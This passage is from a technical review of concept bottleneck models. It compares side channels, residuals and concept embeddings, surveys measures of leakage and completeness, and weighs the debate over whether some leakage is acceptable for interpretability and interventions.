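summed over the training examples. The first term rewards correct concepts. The second rewards a high probability for the correct label, averaged over the possible values of z. The c in the second term is the annotated list, so the label predictor still learns from true concepts, and label errors never pass back through the concept outputs. Only the label shapes z.

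With 20 latent variables there are about a million combinations, so the model draws samples of z instead of adding them all up. Such draws have no useful gradient, so Havasi and colleagues estimate one with a method called REINFORCE, which works by trial and reward:

1. For a training example, draw several values of z from p(z|x).
2. For each one, compute the probability that the label predictor gives to the correct label.
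3. Adjust the network to make each drawn value more likely, in proportion to that probability.

Training reinforces values of z more strongly when they help predict the label, so these values gradually displace the others. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and Havasi and colleagues chose it because it works well when z has few dimensions.

Suppose there is one latent variable, z, and the photographs are half cats and half dogs, all with fur and a tail. Early in training, the label predictor happens to give "cat" a probability of 0.6 when z is 1 and 0.4 when z is 0. For a cat photograph, training pushes z toward 1 with a weight of 0.6 and toward 0 with a weight of 0.4, so z = 1 becomes more likely. For a dog photograph, the weights are reversed. As z starts to differ between cats and dogs, the label predictor learns to rely on it more, which makes the weights more unequal. Eventually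 z is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and the concepts "fur" and "tail" can stay exactly as annotated.

### Switching the channel off

A user may need a prediction that the concepts explain fully. The model then has to infer z from the concepts alone, using p(z|c), rather than from the photograph. One way to estimate p(z|c) is to average the model's predictions for z over every training example with the same concept list, but that means going through the whole dataset for each new prediction.

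Havasi and colleagues instead train a small network with one hidden layer to predict z from c. They call it an amortization network because it does the computation once, in 10 to 20 passes through the data. For the cats and dogs, it learns that z equals 1 in half of the cases where fur and a tail are present. With the channel off, the model samples z as 0 or 1 with equal probability and gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, which is all that the concepts justify.

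The same trained model can make two predictions for each input, one with the side channel and one without. Havasi and colleagues recommend using the side channel when accuracy matters most and a partial explanation is enough.

### The completeness score

Comparing the two predictions also shows how much information the concept set lacks. Havasi and colleagues define the completeness score as

C = I(y;c) / I(y;c,x).

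The numerator is the information the concepts provide about the label, and the denominator is the information the concepts and the input together provide about it. C is 1 for a complete concept set and 0 for concepts unrelated to the label. In the earlier example with four equally likely animals, "two-legged" supplies one of the two bits, so C is 0.5.

For real data, the model's own losses provide an estimate, because the average label loss approximates the uncertainty that remains about the label:

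C ≈ [H(y) − loss without the channel] / [H(y) − loss with the channel].

Both losses use the true concepts. Suppose there are again four equally likely classes, so H(y) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. If the label loss is 0.6 nats without the channel and 0.2 nats with it, then C ≈ 0.79/1.19 ≈ 0.66, so the concepts hold about two-thirds of the available information about the label.

The estimate depends on how well the side channel has trained, and a weak side channel makes a concept set look more complete than it is. If the same channel had only reduced the loss to 0.4 nats, the score would be 0.79/0.99, or about 0.80, even though the concepts would be no better.

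Further concepts may still help after the score reaches 1. On the bird data, the score reached 1 before the accuracy of labels predicted from true concepts had peaked. Havasi and colleagues explain that a concept can hold information the photograph lacks, such as the colour of a hidden belly. A person who knows the colour can still improve the prediction by entering it.

### Training with some concepts withheld

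To test the side channel, Havasi and colleagues trained models on only some of the concepts, withholding whole groups at a time, such as all those derived from blood pressure or about wing colour. The channel had 20 latent variables for the early warning score and 100 for the birds, because adding more did not significantly improve accuracy. All the hard models used autoregressive concept prediction, so differences between them came from the missing concepts.

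Label accuracy matched that of a soft joint model trained on the same groups when the channel was on, and that of a hard model without a channel when it was off. Havasi and colleagues conclude that the side channel holds precisely the information that the soft model leaks. Equal accuracy shows that the side channel holds a similar amount of information to what the soft model leaks, but not that the information is the same.

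Interventions also kept working. On the warning score task, corrections had exactly the same effect however many groups a model was trained on. On the bird task, corrections helped less when a model was trained on only one or two groups, but this difference quickly disappeared as the number of groups grew.

The channel adds little training time when the image model is large. Based on the reported times, training on the birds takes about 4 hours 53 minutes with the channel, compared with 4 hours 37 minutes for the autoregressive model alone. On the warning score, the channel increases training time from 58 minutes to 2 hours 34 minutes.

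### Eight bits are enough for 200 species

The training objective does not limit z to information that the concepts lack. Its second term improves whenever z helps to predict the label, whether z adds new information, repeats the concepts or encodes the label itself. In both models, z was large enough to encode the label. The bird model had 100 bits, although eight can distinguish 200 species, and the warning-score model had 20, although four can distinguish 16 scores. A label predictor could in principle read the answer from z and ignore the concepts, which would still be displayed and correct but would not affect the prediction.

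Koh and colleagues worried in 2020 that interventions would be useless if the model predicted the label through the side channel z alone. Havasi and colleagues found that correcting the concepts helped, which they argue could not happen if the label came only through z.

This is partly because the label predictor is trained on true concepts but only a prediction of z, so it benefits from using a concept whenever the true value holds more information than the input does. Interventions were especially likely to work on the warning score, because its concepts were deliberately blurred and nothing computed from the patient's readings could reproduce them exactly. A label predictor that ignored them would do badly, so interventions were almost certain to help. A bird photograph often identifies the species by itself, so the label predictor can rely more on z and less on the concepts.

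If correcting the concepts improves accuracy, this shows only that the concepts have some influence on the label. If a model predicted most labels from the side channel z and used the concepts only when z left the label uncertain, correct concepts would still improve its accuracy.

### Another bird's concepts

Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, therefore also deliberately gave models wrong information. Their residual is a list of up to 64 real numbers instead of random bits, but their label predictor also trains on true concepts. After training, in separate tests, they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, replaced them with those predicted for a different, randomly chosen image, or replaced the residual with a random one.

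If the concept set is complete, a model that relies on its concepts should fail almost completely with another image's concepts and hardly notice a random residual. These are the label accuracies on the birds, with the majority-vote annotations:

| Model | Unchanged | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 75% | 99% | 2% | none |
| Plain residual | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
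| Decorrelated residual | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Whitened residual | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Mutual information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

The model with a plain residual relies almost entirely on the residual to predict labels, although the concepts alone would have been enough. Giving it another bird's concepts lowers its accuracy by only four percentage points, while giving it a random residual lowers it to 4%. Yet its accuracy still rises from 79% to 93% when it receives true concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore conclude that higher accuracy after correct interventions doesn't prove that a model has little leakage of this kind.

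The methods in the last three rows try to keep the residual from repeating the concepts. Decorrelation penalises the covariance between concept and residual units. Whitening rescales all the units so that none is correlated with any other. Both remove only linear relationships. The mutual information penalty uses an extra network that learns to predict an image's residual from its concepts. Training then penalises the residual if that network predicts it better from its own image's concepts than from another image's.

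The difference between linear and general independence is clearest on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 superclasses of five. Zabounidis and colleagues used the superclass as the only concept information, so the residual only had to distinguish among five classes. All four residual models reached 60% accuracy. When given a random superclass, the three models without the mutual information penalty still scored 59%, so their residuals must also have encoded the superclass.

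The accuracy of the model with the penalty dropped to 8%. A random superclass is right one time in 20, so accuracy would have been at most 5% if the residual held no information about the superclass. The penalty also made corrections more useful. Entering the true superclass raised accuracy from 60% to 83% with the penalty, but only to 72% with a plain residual.

On other tasks the penalty lowered accuracy. On the knee x-rays, accuracy fell from 72% with a plain residual to 67%, below the 69% of a model with no residual. On the birds with the raw crowdworker annotations, it fell from 76% to 73%. Those annotations are so noisy that entering them lowered the accuracy of a model without a residual from 47% to 37%. Zabounidis and colleagues argue that separating the residual from such concepts only does harm, because it forces the label predictor to rely on bad information.

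### How often the channel changes the answer

Even a residual that is independent of the concepts can determine most of the labels. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measure how much a model relies on its side channel by running it once as usual and once with z replaced by a value that doesn't depend on the input. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two runs predict the same label, so a score of 1 means that the side channel never changes the predicted label.

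They also give a margin of error. If the score is 60% on 1,000 test inputs, they put the 95% range for new inputs at 58% to 62%, but the inequality they cite gives about 56% to 64%.

SIS and the completeness score can give opposite results. Suppose a bird model has all 112 concepts, but z encodes the species in eight bits and the label predictor uses only z. The true concepts determine the species, so the amortization network can reconstruct z from them, and the label loss stays low with the channel "off". The completeness score is therefore close to 1, but SIS is close to 0 because fixing z makes the model predict the same species for every photograph. The completeness score is a property of the concept set, so it can be perfect even in a model that makes no direct use of the concepts.

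Debot and Marra tested five designs on photographs of faces and on pairs of handwritten digits whose sum the model had to predict. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the digit task with flexible label predictors, where the concepts (which digit is in each image) are enough to predict the sum without the side channel.

That result may come partly from how they switched off the side channel. For models trained in the usual way, they replaced the channel's vector with its average over the training data, which the label predictor may never have received before. An unfamiliar input could change the label even in a model that relies mainly on its concepts. The models trained to have a high SIS did not have this problem because they learned their replacement value during training.

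To raise the score, Debot and Marra add a penalty for differences between the predictions with and without the channel. On the face data, the most accurate model with a linear label predictor dropped from 84.94% to 84.75% accuracy, while its largest weights for predicting "young" moved from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. The penalty also made models respond better to corrections. It raised the score more than dropout, a method adapted from Kalampalikis and colleagues that sets the whole channel to zero at random during training.

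The penalty can't remove the need for a channel if the label predictor is too simple. On the digit task, models with a linear label predictor were either accurate or independent of the channel, but not both, even though the concepts were complete. A linear predictor can't compute an exclusive-or rule from two concepts, for example, but the channel can supply the units "first without second" and "second without first", which the predictor can add. These units repeat information from the concepts in a form the predictor can use.

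SIS can be misleading on tasks with few labels. If a model answers "yes" for 80% of inputs both with and without its channel, the two sets of answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) even if they are unrelated. A score of 68% would then be no evidence that the concepts determine the answer, so SIS scores need to be compared with the agreement expected by chance.

### Where other designs put the extra information

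Side channels predate the 2022 paper. Mahinpei and colleagues proposed a hybrid model in 2021 that passes the concept values and an unnamed vector to the same neural network, which can mix them in any way. This makes the model accurate, but its structure doesn't separate the concepts' contribution from the vector's.

Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, train unnamed concepts alongside the annotated ones and combine them all in a weighted sum. A weighted sum is easy to read, but Debot and Marra point out that this model also computes the weights from the input. The influence of a named concept such as "fur" can therefore change between photographs for reasons that no concept describes.

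Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou's hybrid post-hoc model starts from a trained network. A simple predictor computes a score for each label from the concepts, a separate residual predictor computes a second score from the network's original features, and the model adds the two. A user can leave out the residual score to see what the concepts alone would predict.

In this design, correcting a concept may not correct the prediction, because the correction changes only the concept part of the sum. Suppose the concepts put "cat" 1 point ahead of "dog" and the residual puts "dog" 4 points ahead. If a correction raises the concepts' lead for "cat" to 3 points, the model still predicts "dog", even if the corrected concept should have decided the answer.

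Shang and colleagues (2024) try to make the residual temporary. According to *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, their incremental design first learns residual directions that capture missing information, then tries to match them with additional concepts that people can understand. Debot and Marra adapted one part of this method, which trains the concepts to predict the label both alone and with the residual, but this raised SIS only slightly.

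Havasi and colleagues (2022) also hoped that people could inspect the latent variables and add any recognisable ones to the concept list. Two years later, Parbhoo, a co-author of that paper, and Ragkousis described such latent variables as difficult to interpret and not necessarily separate from the known concepts. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for missing concepts without adding a side channel. They search a trained network for unnamed features whose relationships with two known concepts contradict the relationship between those concepts.

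A side channel can also determine how the model reasons about the concepts. In a design called the deep concept reasoner, the channel generates a logical rule for each input, and the model applies the rule to the concepts. Debot and Marra imagine an input with five concepts, all present, and the rule "the label is true if all five are present". The rules "true if the first is present" and simply "true" would have given the same label. The user can read the rule but can't see why the channel generated it instead of one of the others, so the explanation is less complete than it looks.

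### Corrections that also update the residual

In all these designs, correcting a concept normally leaves the residual unchanged, even if the concept and the residual are closely related. Suppose the concept list has "talons" but not "hooked beak", and one of the unnamed variables represents hooked beaks. If a person marks talons as present, a hooked beak becomes more likely, but the unnamed variable keeps its old value, so the label predictor receives a combination that makes little sense.

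*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* extends the Gaussian model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues to cover this case. It puts the concepts and the residual variables into one joint Gaussian distribution, so correcting a concept shifts the residual variables by the same conditioning rule that shifts related concepts. The model then samples binary values for both and passes them to a linear label predictor. Training includes an extra loss for labels predicted after every concept has been corrected.

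The researchers tested the model, with 20 residual variables, on two datasets from which they had removed most of the concepts. One was the bird data with 22 of its 112 concepts. The other was AwA2, which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 9 of its 85 concepts. The table shows label accuracy before any correction:

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
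| Linear predictor given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian, no residual | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Concept vectors | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Gaussian with residual, without the extra loss | 64.4% | 91.9% |
| Gaussian with residual, with the extra loss | 68.2% | 91.8% |

The residual raises the Gaussian model's accuracy by about 19 points on the birds and 23 on the animals. On the animals, the model with the residual is far more accurate than a linear predictor given the true concepts, so the residual must supply information that the nine concepts lack.

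The lead over the ordinary network on the bird dataset is less certain. The ordinary network scored 68.6% in the experiment with all 112 concepts and 64.8% in the one with 22, but it doesn't use the concepts, so their number shouldn't affect its score. The two setups may have differed in some other way.

When the researchers corrected all 22 bird concepts, accuracy rose above 90%, higher than a linear predictor can reach from the true concepts alone. The model had combined the corrected concepts with other information from the residual. It also did better than the model with concept vectors when the researchers corrected only a few concepts.

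It's hard to know how much of this comes from updating the residual, because the main comparison doesn't include an otherwise identical model, with the same extra loss, that keeps the residual fixed after a correction. The extra loss clearly matters. As a stress test, the researchers raised the number of residual variables on the bird dataset from 20 to 500. Correcting the concepts then barely changed label accuracy without the extra loss, but with it the model responded to corrections about as well as it had with 20 variables.

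This is the failure that critics of side channels had predicted. It appeared with 500 variables but not with 20, even though 20 bits are more than enough to encode the species. One wrong bit in a short code can indicate a different species, whereas 500 variables can repeat the same information many times. This may be why counting bits overstates the danger of a small channel. Havasi and colleagues used 100 variables, but they trained their label predictor on true concepts, so the stress test doesn't show how their model would behave.

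### Unnamed units in language models

A language model has to predict words on any subject, so named concepts leave out much more of the information it needs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model built by Guide Labs. It's a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden words in a text. An automated system extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and labelled over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with them.

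The concepts sit between the main network and the final layer, which gives every possible output token a score. That score is a sum:

score of token y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y),

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the residual, the part of the score that no concept accounts for. Suppose the score for "goal" is 5.4, made up of 3.1 from "football", 0.9 from "match reports" and 1.4 from the residual. A user who removes "football" will lower the score by exactly 3.1. The residual is visible for every prediction, so a model that bypassed its concepts could not do so unnoticed.

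The division into known and unknown parts follows concept bottleneck generative models, which Ismail and colleagues introduced in 2024. To separate the two parts, their design adds an orthogonality loss, which pushes the vectors for unknown information to be at right angles to those for known concepts. But vectors at right angles can still carry the same information. An unknown vector at a right angle to the "sports" vector could still become active whenever a text is about sports. In image experiments by Zabounidis and colleagues, penalising linear overlap between concepts and residual was likewise much less effective than penalising mutual information.

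Madsen and colleagues, who developed Steerling-8B, trained models over a thousandfold range of computation. By their own measurements, the concepts caused a small loss in performance that did not grow with scale. They also found that larger models predicted concepts more accurately, separated the known and unknown parts more cleanly, and relied more on concepts and less on the residual. They also measured Steerling-8B's average benchmark results, which came within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

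A shrinking residual could mean that the model is making better use of its concepts, or that more unnamed information is leaking into them. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept named "sports" might also encode hidden information about gender. Concept activations can carry this extra information because they vary in strength, as soft concepts do. The sum would still be exact, and removing "sports" would still change the score by the predicted amount, but the name would no longer describe everything the user had removed.

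## Is some leakage acceptable?

When a concept list leaves out something important, a model either loses accuracy or uses information the listed concepts don't cover. Almudévar and colleagues accept the loss, arguing that lower label accuracy in their penalised models indicates less reliance on information from outside the concepts and so isn't a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga takes the opposite view in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). He considers a much less accurate model impractical, and wants researchers to control leakage rather than try to eliminate it.

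The two sides partly disagree about what "interpretable" means. Debot and Marra distinguish two senses. A model is functionally interpretable if a person can follow the calculation that produces the label, such as a weighted sum or a short logical rule. It is representation interpretable if every quantity in that calculation has a meaning people know. If a linear label predictor predicts the species from a single unnamed unit, the calculation is easy to follow, but its only input means nothing to the user. If a large neural network receives only clean concepts, the user understands the inputs but can't follow the calculation. Leakage damages representation interpretability, and a simple label predictor doesn't restore it.

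### Two vectors for every concept

Much of the dispute concerns concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022. For each concept i, the network computes a probability p_i and two vectors from the image, v_i⁺ for "present" and v_i⁻ for "absent". It then mixes them:

v_i = p_i · v_i⁺ + (1 − p_i) · v_i⁻.

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts. If a person marks a concept as present, p_i becomes 1 and the label predictor receives v_i⁺ for that concept.

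Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the "present" vector for fur is (1, 0.2) in a photograph of a cat and (1, 0.8) in a photograph of a dog. The first number stands for fur and the second separates the animals. Confirming that the animal has fur leaves the second number unchanged. In a soft model that encodes the same difference as fur scores of 0.97 and 0.99, entering an exact 1 would erase the difference. A model with concept vectors can therefore stay accurate during corrections even if its concept set is incomplete, but the corrections can't remove leaked information.

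Training for these models also randomly replaces each predicted concept with its true value, usually with a probability of 0.25, so the label predictor learns to use corrected vectors.

Parisini and colleagues argue that concept embedding models leak substantially at every setting. No adjustment in their experiments produced a vector that represented only its concept. On this view, the model isn't interpretable, because a user who reads "fur: 0.98" doesn't know what the label predictor received.

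Almudévar and colleagues' measurements support this only in part. The table gives their measure of extra information, the reduction in uncertainty about omitted properties relevant to the task:

| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 45.5% | 19.8% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Soft bottleneck | 28.1% | 18.1% | 18.5% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Concept vectors | 43.2% | 15.8% | 27.2% | 3.9% | 1.1% |

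On MPI3D and CIFAR-10, the concept vectors hold more of this information than an ordinary network's internal features. On Shapes3D they hold slightly less than a soft bottleneck, and on the bird and animal datasets the differences are within the variation between runs. The vectors also keep information that is irrelevant to the label, such as an object's orientation in Shapes3D. They remove 40.9% of the uncertainty about orientation, compared with 20.6% for the soft model. The extra information does not make label predictions noticeably more accurate than the soft model's on any of the five datasets.

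A model may still be interpretable even if its concept vectors contain other information, since the label predictor may ignore some of what it receives. Espinosa Zarlenga makes this point and argues that critics who call leaky models uninterpretable rarely define the word in a way that an experiment could test.

### The argument for benign leakage

His own argument starts from the claim that real concept sets are incomplete. Automated concept lists don't solve this, he says, because models built on them still trail ordinary networks in their inventors' own tests. These lists also depend on concepts that people can express in words and a pretrained model that covers the field, which specialised tasks may lack.

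If the concept set is incomplete, the input contains information about the label that the true concepts lack, I(Y;X|C). A model can use this information only if it arrives by some route other than the true concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga treats it as a weak assumption that losing accuracy is highly undesirable, and cites user studies in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability. Under that assumption, a model with an incomplete concept set has to leak to be useful.

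The accuracy lost by preventing leakage depends heavily on the concept list. With 20 of the 85 animal concepts, Almudévar and colleagues measured 89.9% label accuracy for a hard autoregressive model and 91.6% for an ordinary network. With only nine concepts, hard models in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* reached 68.2% against 92.5%. The setups differ, but a somewhat longer list seems to have recovered most of the lost accuracy without any leakage.

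The next step is to say which leakage is harmless. Espinosa Zarlenga splits the model's representation of each concept into a part C̄_i, which changes when a person corrects the concept, and a residual part R_i, which doesn't. He writes Ĉ_−i for the representations of all the other concepts, C_−i for their true values, and R for all the residual parts together. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

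- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual supplies everything about the label that the true concepts lack.
- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i). Once the rest of the representation is known, the correctable part still adds as much about the label as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

The earlier example with four equally likely animals shows what each condition excludes. Its only concept, "two-legged", supplies one of the two bits needed to identify a cat, dog, ostrich or penguin. Both quantities in the middle columns should equal 1 bit. The last column gives the lowest possible label loss when the concept has its true value.

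| What the residual encodes | I(Y; R \| C) | I(Y; C̄ \| R) | Lowest label loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Cat or ostrich (0), dog or penguin (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Which of the four animals it is | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the one-bit residual is benign. An empty residual fails on sufficiency, and one that identifies the animal outright fails on localisation because the number of legs then adds no information.

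Espinosa Zarlenga says that a hybrid model, which has free, unnamed units alongside its concept outputs, may well meet the definition because it keeps the two separate. But separation is not enough if the animal can be identified from the free units alone. He also concedes that benign leakage can't guarantee useful corrections, since a label predictor might not use the concepts, however cleanly the model represents them.

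### Training with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the usual joint training loss. For each training example, the program sets every concept to its true value and computes the label loss again:

L_int = average of −log p(y | g(x | C := c)).

Here g(x | C := c) is the model's representation of the input x with all its concepts set to their annotated values c. The weight λ_int scales the term. Computing the term requires one more run of the label predictor per example, which added about 10% to the training time of a concept embedding model.

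The link to sufficiency takes three steps:

1. After a full correction, the label predictor has the true concepts C and the residual R. The lowest average loss it can reach is H(Y | C, R), the uncertainty that remains about the label.
2. That quantity equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).
3. H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising I(Y; R | C), up to its limit of I(Y; X | C).

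The proof assumes that the label predictor is flexible enough to reach the minimum, and that a correction sets the concept part exactly and leaves the residual unchanged. It doesn't establish localisation, because in the table of four animals the loss is zero for both the one-bit residual and the residual that identifies the animal, so the formula doesn't favour the benign one.

Espinosa Zarlenga offers a hypothesis for this part, not a proof. Neural networks tend to learn the simplest solution that works. If training supplies the true concepts, the simplest solution is to use them and let the residual learn only what is missing, because a model that ignored them would have to encode the same information again.

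He tested this with an ordinary network that had no concept loss. He chose 22 units in its second-to-last layer and overwrote them with the true values of 22 bird concepts, but only when computing the extra loss term. After training, the units' own outputs resembled those concepts, with an average ROC-AUC (the AUC from the earlier leakage tests) of 80.8%, where 50% is chance. Correcting the units also improved the label predictions. The extra loss evidently pushes concept information towards the units being corrected.

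The residual may still duplicate information in the concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues trained the plain residual model's label predictor on true concepts, which amounts to training on the full-intervention loss. The concepts were complete, so the residual had nothing to add, yet the model relied on it almost entirely. Simplicity did not keep that residual from encoding the species. This result weakens the hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because the two studies differ in other ways, including the label predictor.

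### Twenty-two concepts and 500 free units

The main experiment uses the bird photographs and seven randomly chosen concept groups out of 28, which together contain 22 concepts. The leaky model is a hybrid with 500 free units alongside the concepts and λ_int set to 5. The comparison model has no free units, and its label predictor was trained independently on the true concepts. Both label predictors are linear.

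The hybrid identified the correct species in 73.3% of photographs, compared with 47.6% for the non-leaky model. Their concept predictions were almost equally good, with average ROC-AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%. The hybrid also did better as more concepts were corrected. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the non-leaky model with every concept corrected, so the hybrid's free units must hold information that the 22 concepts do not.

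Espinosa Zarlenga then asked whether the two models use the concepts in the same way. For every species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each label predictor and counted how many appeared on both lists.

| Model compared with a non-leaky model | Average overlap out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Another non-leaky model, from a different random start | 4.45 |
| Hybrid with the extra loss | 4.31 |
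| Hybrid without the extra loss | 2.01 |

The hybrid had 522 inputs, but its largest weights were nearly always on the same few concepts as the non-leaky model's. The result held for other numbers of top weights. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the hybrid shouldn't count as interpretable if the non-leaky model does.

The extra loss also made other designs respond to corrections again on these 22 concepts, including joint models that pass on logits and concept embedding models trained without random corrections. He reports similar trends on four more tasks. One of them has 717 kinds of scene and only about 20 photographs of each, which made memorisation so likely that he also switched off 75% of the free units at random during training. On the animal photographs with nine concepts, the loss made joint soft models more accurate than independent ones before any correction, but their accuracy dropped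 when corrections began, because those models keep their leaked information in the concept values that corrections overwrite.

Missing concepts may not explain most of the hybrid's lead. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that a linear predictor given the true values of 22 bird concepts classified 84.9% of photographs correctly. If Espinosa Zarlenga's 22 concepts are about as informative, a non-leaky model with perfect concept predictions would beat the hybrid. Wrong concept predictions would then be the main reason the non-leaky model reached only 47.6%, and the free units would largely be making up for those errors. They would probably be carrying information that the concepts should have supplied, which localisation was supposed to prevent.

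### What the largest weights leave out

Equal concept scores are weak evidence about leakage. The overlap in weights is better evidence because it concerns the label predictor. It shows that the hybrid ranks the named concepts much as a non-leaky model does, but it doesn't show that the named concepts determine the answer.

Suppose five concepts each have a weight of 3, the 500 free units each have a weight of 0.1, and every value lies between 0 and 1. The concepts have the five largest weights, but together they can change a species' score by at most 15 points, while the free units can change it by up to 50. Outside this example, free units can take values well above 1, so even a single unit with a small weight can have a large effect.

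Judging by the accuracy figures, the free units seem to matter a great deal. If the hybrid's predicted concepts alone give no more than the non-leaky model's 47.6% accuracy, the free units must determine the answer for at least a quarter of the photographs.

Other studies have found that many small contributions can add up to an accurate prediction. Sun and colleagues trained a linear model on random "concepts", then removed the most important tenth of them. The model still correctly classified about 20% of CIFAR-100 images, where guessing would give 1%, and about 90% of flower photographs. According to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), a linear classifier on a random, untrained concept layer can match an ordinary network once the layer has about as many outputs as the network has features. ResNet-18, the image network in the bird experiment, has 512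 features, so 500 free units are nearly enough to form an ordinary classifier alongside the concepts.

Researchers have therefore looked for measures that cover more than the top of the list. *VLG-CBM* (2024) proposes the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of nonzero weights per class. By that count, the hybrid could use up to 522 inputs per species and the non-leaky model at most 22. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* instead counts the concepts that contribute to a given decision. In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) measure how much irrelevant concepts contribute, on the grounds that a transparent model can still base its decisions on irrelevant information.

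Two tests from earlier work would answer the question more directly: giving the hybrid another bird's concepts and computing Debot and Marra's independence score for its free units. A high score would strongly support Espinosa Zarlenga's claim that the hybrid is as interpretable as the non-leaky model.

### Corrections as evidence

Espinosa Zarlenga treats intervenability as a practical test of whether a model reasons from concepts as an expert would. Parisini and colleagues give it less weight, because a model can respond well to corrections and still leak. The hybrid is consistent with both views, since it leaks but responds well to corrections.

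Debot and Marra explain why a good response to corrected concept values is weak evidence of interpretability. The response depends on how much the model uses its concepts, whether the corrected values resemble the training data, and how the model is designed. Only the first factor relates to representation interpretability, and only partly, because a model can use its concepts heavily while its side channel still supplies much of the information about the label.

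The full-intervention loss weakens the evidence further. It trains the label predictor on corrected concepts, so the model should respond better to corrections whether or not its explanations have improved. Espinosa Zarlenga also chose λ_int by how well each model responded to corrections on validation data. That is a sensible way to build a correctable model, but it makes a good response to corrections weaker evidence of anything else.

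A model that responds well to corrections on average won't necessarily protect every user either. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), which studies hybrid models with incomplete concept sets, shows that sufficiency and localisation don't guarantee that correct interventions are harmless. Part of the problem may be that in training, the ordinary label loss covers photographs with no corrections and the new loss covers photographs with every concept corrected, while a person will usually correct a few. The random corrections in concept embedding models come closer to this. At a probability of 0.25, they replace an average of 5.5 out of 22 concepts, and practically never all of them.

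One defence of leaky models is that partial corrections can also harm models that don't leak. Suppose a label is positive when at least one of two concepts is present, and the model predicts (0, 1) when the truth is (1, 0). The predicted label is still correct because the two mistakes cancel. Correcting only the second concept gives (0, 0), which makes the label wrong. A fair comparison should therefore test whether partial corrections harm leaky models more than non-leaky ones.

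### A separate channel or a hidden one

Espinosa Zarlenga counts both side channels and extra information inside concept values as leakage. His main experiment mostly tests the side channel, since the hybrid has 500 separate units for information the concepts leave out. The experiment gives little support to a joint soft model whose value for "fur" also encodes "cat".

If the extra information sits in separate units, correcting the value for "fur" changes only that concept, and a user can compare the predictions with and without those units. If the information sits in the value for "fur" itself, correcting that value deletes the information along with the mistake. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 would also remove most of the hidden information, but a label predictor trained only on soft values may fail on rounded ones.

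Concept embedding models fall in between. Debot and Marra treat the two vectors of each concept as a side channel and the probability as the concept. Giving every photograph the same two vectors for each concept switches the channel off, so that only the probabilities vary. But the vectors still carry the concept's name, so a user might reasonably assume that they hold only information about that concept. A separate channel can also mislead users if its designer displays the concepts without saying how often the unnamed units determine the prediction.

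The opposing papers are closer on separate channels than their titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, an extra latent variable for task information outside the concepts, so that the named concept values can stay free of leakage. Havasi and colleagues designed their side channel as a remedy for leakage. The label term in their loss also uses the true concepts together with the unnamed variables, and it matches the full-intervention loss except for the sampling. Their model passes on hard concepts, whereas the 2026 hybrid passes on soft ones, which could also leak.

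Espinosa Zarlenga compares his position to work on sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into features that people can often name. Researchers use these features to steer a model without expecting them to account for everything it computes. The comparison supports allowing leakage as a way to keep control of a model, but it doesn't show that the named features explain a particular output.

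### Audit, correction and prediction

Espinosa Zarlenga's best reply to his critics is that a non-leaky model with missing concepts also gives only a partial explanation, and its answers are less accurate. This reply conflates explaining the model's answer with explaining the correct answer. If a hard model labels a photograph "crow", its concepts fully account for that label, even if the bird is a raven and the list has no concept that separates the two. But those concepts can't fully explain why the bird is a raven. A leaky model identifies the species correctly more often, but its concepts may not account for its answer.

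The critics have the stronger case when it comes to audits, because an auditor needs to know the model's own reasons. Suppose an x-ray model has learned to recognise the scanner used for the sickest patients. In a hybrid model, the free units can pass this information straight to the label predictor without it showing in any concept. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate worry but sets them aside as a general problem of neural networks. His reply is strongest in the form that a clean bottleneck doesn't prevent them either, since the concept predictor could use the scanner to predict "bone spurs". But the shortcut then has to show up as a concept, which a radiologist can check against the x-ray. If a side channel can be switched off, an auditor can make some use of it by examining the cases where the predictions with and without it differ.

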